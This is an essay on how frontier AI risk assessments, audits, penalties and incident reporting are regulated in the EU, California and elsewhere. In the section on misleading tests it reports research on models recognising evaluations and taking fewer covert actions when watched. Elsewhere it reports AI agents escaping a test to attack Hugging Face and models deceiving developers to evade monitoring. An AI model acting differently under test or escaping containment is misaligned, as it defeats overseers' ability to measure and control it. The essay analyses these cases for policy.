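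The calculation is still worth doing because it shows people what they disagree about. The two teams above can look for evidence about the aided chance instead of arguing over whether the model is "safe". An official should be suspicious of an assessment that gives one number without a range, and even more suspicious of one that gives no reasons for its inputs.

### What the laws require at each step

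Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to explain and follow their own procedures. Australia has announced what it wants but has not published a bill.

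| Step | EU | California | Australia (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the dangers | The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation. Developers must look for others too | Those within the law's definition of catastrophic risk | "Serious risks", with no definition yet |
| Test capabilities | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests | The company describes its own thresholds and how it assesses them | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
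| Estimate likelihood and severity | The Code requires it, in numbers or in words | No set method | No details yet |
| Judge the safeguards | The Code requires safety and security measures and checks on whether they work | The company describes how it applies and reviews them | Security controls at every stage |
| Compare with a limit | The company sets its own measurable tiers | The company sets its own thresholds | No details yet |
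| Decide | Under the Code, go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria | The company describes how it reviews the assessment when deciding on release or extensive internal use | No details yet |
| Reassess | When the company has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold | New report for a substantially modified model; yearly review of the framework | Companies must respond to updated standards |

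Only the EU's Code prescribes in much detail how companies should assess risk. A signatory must estimate likelihood, and must consider loss of control even if it thinks the subject far-fetched. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and a developer that doesn't sign the Code may show compliance with the Act in another way.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves more to the company. It lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including the use of outside assessors and the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the bill does not say what the approach should be, so a developer with a poor one can meet this requirement by describing it accurately. More importantly, the developer must follow the framework it has published. If it makes a material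 change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a frontier model in California, its transparency report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may put this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The public sees much less about the risk from developers' internal use of their models. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of that risk in confidence, must restrict them to staff who need them, and doesn't have to release them under public records law. There are good security reasons for this, but it means nobody outside the office can notice if its staff misread a summary or don't read it.

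New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California in relying on each company's own framework. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. Illinois adds outside audits, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can only determine whether the company followed it.

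Australia could end up with either approach. Its announcement of 10 November 2026 includes a duty to publish safety and security frameworks, similar to California's, and a duty to respond to updated standards, which could let the government prescribe a method later. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not decided what independent evaluation will involve or how to protect companies' sensitive information. These gaps are common elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of US state bills with rules abroad, finds growing agreement on the broad outline of the rules but not on key definitions and scope.

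### Disclosure or a binding standard

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that it eases the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on too little evidence and acting too late. If companies have to publish what they do now, legislators can learn enough to write better rules later. Scott Singer and colleagues make this argument in Carnegie's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) had already outlined the "trust but verify" approach for California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California build up independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

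Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, one adviser is at OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California office that receives companies' reports. Their new jobs don't make their argument wrong, but they are relevant to deciding how much to trust companies.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reached a similar view in October 2026. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This position is attractive partly because it holds developers to their own commitments, which makes it hard for them to argue that the duties are impossible to meet.

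The argument is good for the first year or two of regulation, and California's law took effect in January 2026. It is weaker if the disclosures contain little evidence. A transparency report might state only that "safeguards reduce cyber risk to an acceptable level". In the worked case, an official could not learn the number of attackers, the aided chance of success, or the limit from that sentence. Legislators might not learn enough from such reports to write a standard, even after ten years.

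SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If one developer promises to stop if a model completes three of ten simulated attacks, and another promises to "consider further measures as appropriate", a court could easily find only the first promise broken. Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's framework.

Supporters of binding standards want the government to decide what is good enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a framework in which the government sets binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle and penalizes companies that miss them (ARI, 2026). The fixed cycle sensibly addresses the worry about locking in mistakes, because officials would have to review each standard even if nobody complained. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting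 to determine whether a model is safe to release, and compares this with the checks the United States makes on other products before sale. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of testing AI, because regulators have to guess what people will do with a general-purpose model, whereas they know what a crash is like when they test a car seat.

Experts advising California's governor recommended on 18 November 2026 that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for AI developers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature agrees, California will add standards to the disclosure requirements it pioneered little more than a year earlier.

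A law could take a middle course that none of the three American laws takes. It could require every assessment to state its scenarios, its estimates with ranges, its limit and its reasons, but let the company set the figures. Companies could file the dangerous details confidentially. This would standardize the form of the assessment without writing into law tests that may be out of date in a year, and it would give legislators the evidence that the disclosure approach was supposed to provide. A company could still choose convenient figures, but it would have to record them where an official could challenge them.

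Officials should also rely on a bill's verbs more than its title. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a newsletter article on state legislation, complains that sponsors call all kinds of bills "transparency" measures because the word sounds lighter than "regulation". Verbs such as "publish" and "describe" create a duty to disclose, while "shall not deploy unless" creates a standard.

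### Who should set the limit

A company knows its model better than the government does, which is a reason to let it choose the tests. That knowledge doesn't qualify it to set the limit on risk, such as how many additional disasters per century are acceptable, because the limit depends on what the public should tolerate. The company also has a financial incentive to set a lenient limit, since it earns revenue from the models the limit allows.

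Setting a limit for each company also doesn't cap the total risk to the public. Suppose ten developers offer models like the one in the worked case, and each stops 95% of attackers, so each meets its own limit of 0.01. If their safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries all ten has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of getting help from at least one. If all fifty attackers do this, they cause about 0.08 extra disasters a year, eight times what each company considered tolerable.

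Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against competitors, which creates another problem. If a rival's unprotected model is already available, a developer can argue that attackers have a 0.5% chance anyway, so its own model adds no risk and needs no safeguards. The rival can then use the same argument. California's definition of catastrophic risk partly prevents this, because its exception for publicly available information doesn't cover information provided by other AI models of this kind.

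The objections to a state limit are practical. Officials would have to publicly accept a number of expected disasters, which ministers would be reluctant to do. A company that planned to stop 99% of attackers might also do less once the state had announced that 95% was enough. And because the inputs are so uncertain, a precise legal limit would mostly lead companies to hire consultants whose estimates fell below it. A state could reasonably begin with broad bands. For instance, it could treat any credible estimate above one extra disaster in 50 years as unacceptable and require a detailed justification for anything above one in 500 years. These figures are only illustrations, but bands this wide would still be usable when estimates differ too much for a single number to be useful.

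### When the assessment should happen

Before training, there is no model to test, so the company can only forecast from earlier or smaller models and check whether its security is good enough for what it expects to build. But changing plans is cheap at this stage because the company hasn't yet spent the money on training.

A company has its best evidence about a model's risks just before release, when changing course is expensive. By then it knows what it will sell and to whom, and its testers have had months with the model. But it has also paid for the training and may have told customers a release date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a scholar's warning that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

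A rule that applies only at release also comes too late for risks that arise during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so the vetting before public release that Sexton proposes wouldn't have prevented the attack. Even an assessment before internal use might have missed the risk, because the test was part of finding out what the agents could do. Companies therefore need to assess how well a test is contained before they run it.

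SB 53 covers all of these stages, but unevenly. A company's framework must cover internal use, but the state normally receives summaries of the risk from that use every three months. If a company sends one on 31 March and starts using a new model the next day, officials may first read about it at the end of June. The company can also publish its transparency report when it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. The EU's Code asks for lighter tests during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. California's advisers want independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

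The most sensible sequence is a short assessment before training, a full one before the company uses the model widely internally, and an update before release. If a legislature will require only one assessment, it should set the deadline at the start of extensive internal use. The model exists by then, so testers can examine it, but the company has not yet promised it to customers.

### How good the published frameworks are

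In the most detailed check so far, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published all 780 scores with reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best existing practices |
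|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any developer on every criterion. Its overall score would be 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve most in governance, where they can borrow practices from banks and airlines. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A law could reasonably require improvements in governance now. In risk analysis, however, even a combination of every company's best work would score only 39%, which suggests that the methods are still immature and that a strict legal standard for them would be premature.

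These scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly because it never described its careful work. The benchmark comes from SaferAI's own earlier proposal, and scoring involves judgement, so the difference between 18% and 22% means little. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their study appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and Anthropic rewrote its policy, so some frameworks may now be better and others worse.

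The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, supports the same broad finding. It considers the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management companies now use, but finds their effectiveness uncertain. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, partly because little of the relevant information is public.

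### Signs of a weak assessment

Vague thresholds are the easiest failure to spot. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". An official can give two outside experts the threshold and the test results and ask each whether the model has crossed it. If they disagree, the threshold is too vague. A precise threshold can still be a poor measure of risk. "Answers 70% of 600 chemistry questions" is clear, but it may have little to do with whether anyone could make a weapon with the model's help.

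Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" are a related sign, especially next to a promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use them for significant decisions and don't make clear who has the final say. The official should ask for the name of the person who can stop a release and check whether that person is also responsible for sales.

It's harder to judge a company that changes its limits. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces the list of changes in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework:

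- On 2 March 2026 the company revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk.
- On 8 June it revised the threshold for automated AI research, and also the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- On 24 July it revised the threshold for automated research again.

Anthropic's stated reasons for its changes, such as better tracking "the threat model of concern", are reasonable in themselves, and a company that never revised a threshold in such a fast-moving field would be negligent. But its list of changes doesn't show whether any model had reached the old limits. Publishing a list is better than publishing nothing, and Stelling and colleagues complain that without one, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. The list is much less useful without the old text, though, and when the researchers collected the documents, the earlier versions were no longer on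 the company's portal, so readers couldn't compare the old wording with the new.

To find out whether a company changed a limit because a model had reached it, an official needs the old text, the new text and the test results from the weeks before the change. The official should then judge the current model by both versions. If the model fails the old version and passes the new one, the company should explain the change in detail. California's requirement to justify material changes gives officials a reason to ask for that explanation, and a law could also require companies to keep old versions online.

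Removing fixed limits altogether creates a different danger, because risk could then rise gradually without anyone noticing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, feared that abandoning "binary thresholds" could have this "frog-boiling effect". Suppose each new model adds 0.004 disasters a year to the one before. Each increase looks small, but by the third model they total 0.012, which is above the tolerance of 0.01 in the worked case. Officials who compare each model only with its predecessor would miss this.

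The last failure is an assessment that the company finishes after it has decided to release the model. Imagine that a release committee approves a model on 3 June and the company tells its largest customers on 5 June. The biology testers deliver their results on 9 June, and the model and its system card are published together on 12 June. The public sees a report published on time, but the company may have broken its own framework if it had committed to reviewing the assessment as part of the decision. An official can discover this by asking when the testers received the final version of the model, delivered their results and heard of the committee's decision. The official can also ask for an example of an assessment that delayed a release or changed its terms. If a company has assessed a dozen models and has no such example, it may have been lucky, but it's more likely that the assessments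 had no influence on its decisions.

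## Checking the assessments and enforcing the duty

An official who asks whether an assessment ever delayed a release still has only the company's answer. The company may leave out something embarrassing, or it may answer honestly and be wrong. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general, which the state says is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, so it may not know the full number either. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

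### Who can check, and what they need to see

| Check | What the checker must see | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspection | The model without its safeguards, internal test results, and staff who have to answer questions | Whether the company's claims match its records, and whether its results can be repeated | What happens between inspections |
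| Outside audit | The versions of the model that the company tested, the full test records, and the people who ran the tests | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework is good enough, unless the law sets a standard |
| Evaluators inside the company | Models during training and internal use, and the discussions that lead to a release | Problems as they arise, before staff have written them up | Anything the public can rely on, if the company controls what they publish |
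| Disclosure by an employee | The employee sees only part of the company; the official needs documents and a second witness | That a particular event took place or a document exists | How common the problem is |

Each kind of access lets an inspector check something different. Suppose a company reports that its safeguards stopped 95% of expert attempts at misuse. An inspector with access to the model can repeat the attempts and see whether the figure is accurate. But if the company ran the test four times and reported only the best result, the inspector could discover this only from the internal results. The inspector would then have to interview staff to learn who decided to leave out the other three results, and why.

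Checkers often get much less than this. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it had only "limited access" to information about the model. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that this made the results hard to interpret. An evaluator with limited access should publish the terms of that access next to the score, because readers may otherwise mistake a shallow test for a thorough one.

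When a government inspects a company, it can require answers and punish false ones, while an auditor who doesn't get a document can only record that it was missing. But public bodies have few technical staff, so they can't look at every model closely.

Outside evaluators working inside a company could catch problems that an audit before release would miss. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and an evaluator on site could have asked beforehand what kept the agents contained. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed the same month, asked experts to consider requiring every large developer to host state-designated verifiers for periodic audits.

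The value of these promises depends on the contracts between the evaluators and the companies. An official should ask whether the evaluators can look at an internal model without an appointment, whether they can contact a government without the company's permission, and whether the company can dismiss them after a bad finding. If the company can dismiss them, the arrangement is closer to consultancy. Evaluators who work in the same office for years may also come to think like the staff they are checking, so rotating them would be sensible.

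### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI models. The law requires the agency to set procedures for suspending or removing a verifier over conflicts of interest, misleading statements or lapses in cybersecurity (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a registry for everyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law, whether or not they are designated under SB 813.

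Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework. Its main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

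Newsom's order moved up the agency's deadlines under both laws. Illinois's audits begin after the second deadline but before registration becomes mandatory in California.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | California must publish its criteria for verifiers (the law allowed until 1 January 2028) |
| 1 December 2027 | California must have its auditor registry ready (the law allowed until 1 January 2029) |
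| 1 January 2028 | Illinois starts to require yearly outside audits of large developers |
| 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may sell covered audits in California |

The criteria are due in May, and verifiers can qualify only after that. Each verifier must then report yearly to the agency and the legislature. Its first report is due at least 12 months after its designation, so none is likely before mid-2028. The reports will describe the verifier's methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but they don't have to include what it found in any model. Illinois will therefore provide the first real evidence on whether compulsory audits of frontier developers find anything.

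AB 1405's independence rules are reasonably strict. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. But the legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job as soon as their work on the audit ends, which gives anyone who hopes to work at a frontier developer a reason to be lenient.

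The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state make testing compulsory, license verifiers, and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, according to CalMatters. A verifier that loses its designation under SB 813 can still sell audits, but one that lost its licence in a compulsory system would probably lose most of its business. Revocation would therefore be a stronger deterrent, and a fair appeal process would matter more.

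These are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra responded by promising to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention verification in the statement CalMatters quoted. The expert panel in the RAND study rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures, so supporters are likely to face resistance.

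### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Most of an auditor's value comes from its willingness to deliver bad news. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But companies usually hire their own auditors, a conflict of interest that Bauer-Kahan has pointed out herself (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

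Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. His account is more believable than most criticism of auditors because he works in the field. This pressure is also harder to regulate than bribery, because an evaluator may choose the milder of two defensible wordings without anyone asking.

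SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable report, but the verifier still has a financial reason to keep its client happy. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from each of five developers. A harsh report puts a fifth of its income at risk, and the other four clients will probably hear about it. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm, but an auditor of frontier developers has only a handful of potential clients.

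The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 is the best-known precedent from finance. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly wrong. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their auditors.

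Two lessons carry over to AI. Selling other services to a client can compromise an auditor, so a verifier shouldn't also help a developer design its safeguards. Someone also has to inspect the auditors, which California's designation process begins to do, although annual reports on methods are a poor substitute for inspecting an auditor's files.

The November report suggests that California consider assigning auditors itself. The two arrangements compare as follows:

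| | Company chooses and pays | State assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Next contract depends on | The company's goodwill | The state's opinion of the auditor's work |
| Speed | Fast, since the two sides may already have an agreement | Slower, especially the first time |
| Technical fit | The company knows which skills its model requires | Officials may send biologists to a cyber problem |
| Confidentiality | The company picks someone it trusts with its secrets | The company must open its systems to a stranger |
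| Main way to fail | Mild reports | Political pressure, or a weak auditor whom nobody can replace |

For compulsory audits, it is better for the state to assign the auditor, because pressure from clients undermines an audit's purpose. But the state may have few verifiers to choose from. If only four qualify and two have recently worked for the company, two remain. In a sensible version, the company would pay a fixed fee to the state, which would randomly select a verifier with the right skills and appoint it as auditor for three years. The company could object to a documented conflict of interest but could not dismiss the auditor. To discourage lazy work, a government institute could repeat a tenth of the tests.

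Even a state-assigned auditor might depend on the company for equipment. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided free. METR also used an OpenAI model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's conclusions were wrong.

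The November report would help cover the cost by funding CalCompute, California's planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. A 10% surcharge on a $4 million audit would raise $400,000. The surcharge makes sense if audits are compulsory, but while they are voluntary, it taxes only the companies that choose to be audited. Public computers also wouldn't fix the problem with the model, so investigators should repeat part of the analysis with a model from a different developer.

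### When the tests mislead

An independent auditor with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

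Models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought someone was testing them than when they didn't, so part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. The problem is probably growing, since Bengio and colleagues warn that models recognise tests more often than they used to.

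Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of tasks it thinks are real but only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in real use is 10%, so the test result understates the problem by a factor of more than three.

Auditors can reduce the error by building tests from records of real use and by comparing test results with what the company's monitoring finds after release. They can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it identified the task as a possible test, although the reasoning may not show this. These methods all require internal records, so an auditor who can only send questions to the finished model can do very little about test recognition.

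Scores also depend on how testers run a test. A model often does better with more computing power per answer, so a tester with little computing power may miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. Better tools, more attempts or a longer time limit can also raise a score. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks with a one-hour limit, and an auditor finds 40% with a ten-hour limit. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to a criminal group that can run the model all weekend. An audit report should state the computing power, tools, time limit and number of attempts for every score, and explain why a real attacker would not have greater resources.

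These limits weaken a company's claim that its model can't do something dangerous much more than an admission that it can. If a model builds a working attack during a test, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may have given it too little help. A regulator should therefore ask for much stronger evidence for the claim than for the admission.

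### Employees who speak up

Employees may know which results the company left out, so protecting them is one of the least expensive ways to check an assessment. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. According to National Law Review, a covered employee can sue over retaliation and ask a court for a quick order to stop it, whereas only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its other duties under the act.

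The protection is weak because it applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices an AI agent's traffic leaving a test environment has seen something the state needs to know about, but these clauses may not protect the engineer, because safety isn't part of the job. They also leave out a contractor hired to try to break a model's safeguards, who isn't an employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening protections that critics had wanted.

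California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, so the word "illusion" goes too far. But the statute is less useful when dangerous conduct is legal, as it may be when a company fully complies with a weak framework. California's advisers seem to accept part of the criticism, since the November report recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees. Protection should also cover every current employee, because the people who first notice a problem often work outside the safety team.

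Legislators also have to decide whether to keep employees' reports confidential. The California Legislature's bill exempts covered employees' reports from public records law. This protects people who could lose their careers if colleagues identified them, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the state acted on a report. Publishing a yearly count of reports received, investigated and closed would solve much of that problem without identifying anyone.

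Officials should investigate an employee's disclosure before acting on it. The employee may misunderstand a test or have a grievance, and even an accurate account covers only a small part of the company. An inspector can use the disclosure to decide which records to demand.

### What a penalty is worth to a large company

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $30 billion, or about $577 million a week, knows that an honest assessment would delay a release. If the delay loses 1% of one week's turnover, it costs the company about $5.8 million. If the company instead publishes a false statement and has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $0.5 million. Lying would cost the company less money even if detection were certain, because the fine would be at most $1 million.

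The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, the maximum is $900 million. The table shows how likely detection must be for the expected fine to exceed the cost of the delay.

| Fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $10 million | 58% |
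| $90 million (a tenth of the EU maximum) | 6.4% |
| $900 million (the EU maximum) | 0.6% |

The $90 million row is more realistic than the last one, because regulators seldom start with the maximum. California's penalty applies to each violation. With a 50% chance of detection, a company would have to risk twelve separate $1 million penalties before lying cost more than the delay.

The calculation leaves out several things that make lying less attractive. Customers may leave a company that has deceived a regulator, and people who suffer harm can sue. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more than California's fine. If the model brings in 40% of turnover and is off the market for four weeks, the company loses about $920 million, roughly as much as the maximum EU fine. Many managers also don't want to cause a disaster, whatever the penalty.

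Other omissions have the opposite effect. A delay could cost much more than 1% of a week's turnover if a rival releases first, and managers who think nobody will check may put the chance of detection close to zero. Deterrence therefore depends on both audits and large fines. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% increases the expected cost of a $90 million fine from $9 million to $45 million, but adds at most $0.4 million if fines are capped at $1 million. California would get more from its new verifiers if it also tied SB 53's penalties to turnover.

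### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It normally begins by requesting documents or information. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for ignoring a request, or answering it with misleading information, is the same as for breaking the underlying duty. This is valuable because a company can't escape a large penalty for a dangerous model by accepting a small one for hiding the evidence. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is a short time for a complex investigation, and they will be hard to judge until it has completed a contested case.

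In the United States, the most important case so far is California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on older laws. Reuters describes it as the first by a state over the year's AI cyberattacks, and attorneys general elsewhere are also investigating. NPR reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to share information. If the court finds that the company obstructed the investigation, the argument for legal rights of access will be much stronger, because a state attorney general has more power to obtain documents than any auditor a company hires.

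California also wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. A judge who issued this order would have to decide what safe testing requires and find someone able to check that OpenAI complies. The order might then subject OpenAI alone to the compulsory outside verification that legislators removed from SB 53.

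## Requiring companies to report incidents

A risk assessment is a forecast, even when an independent auditor has checked it. Officials can use incident reports, which describe what models actually did, to find out which forecasts were wrong. The reports can also warn other developers, who often rely on similar test environments and safeguards.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for a reporting system. Such a system makes companies and officials aware of new risks, pushes developers towards better safety practices, and gives policymakers enough information to regulate well. Chayes and colleagues add that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so the state needs a way to learn about the harms that still occur. Existing regulators may already have the power to deal with some of the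 problems reported.

Suppose ten developers share a weakness in how they contain AI agents during tests, and each has a 20% chance a year of a minor escape that reveals it. If all ten share their reports and the escapes are independent, each company's chance of learning about the weakness that year rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The example is plausible, since *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

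### Which events count

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". In the text that AGORA reproduces, there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

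SB 53 requires developers to report the first kind of incident only if somebody gets hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. The state might hear of it only after the thieves had used the model in an attack. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

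Legislators have twice written a broader definition, but neither survived. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both covered events that showed an increased risk of catastrophe even if nobody was harmed, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's wording supports his claim.

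Those broader definitions would have included near misses, which Kolt and colleagues also want developers to report. Near misses are useful because they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters, but earlier and more often. Existing collections mostly leave them out. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started by an industry and civil society group, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but these covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use.

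Near misses are harder to define in AI than in most industries because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If a model writes malicious code in a sealed laboratory because a tester asked it to, that is a test result rather than a near miss. A workable definition would cover any case in which a model crosses a boundary that the developer meant to hold, whether or not harm follows. An agent that reaches the internet from a closed test would count, while companies could report failed attempts as a monthly total.

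The definition also has to cover events before release. Chayes and colleagues describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, and SB 53's findings describe it in almost the same words, but the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. SB 53 does require companies to report incidents from internal use, and the state's reporting form must cover it, so the main obstacle to reporting such an attack in California is the level of harm the law requires.

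### Who must report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report incidents. But the developer is often not the first to notice one. The victim of an attack, a customer who runs the model, or the cloud company that hosts it may notice weeks earlier.

Other laws already require some victims to report. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that British and European data protection law treats a breach the same way whether or not a human carried it out, so the organisation that lost the data still has its usual duties. The law is less clear about who is responsible for the agent's actions. A company that suffers an attack may therefore have to report it within days, while the developer of the attacking agent has no equivalent duty.

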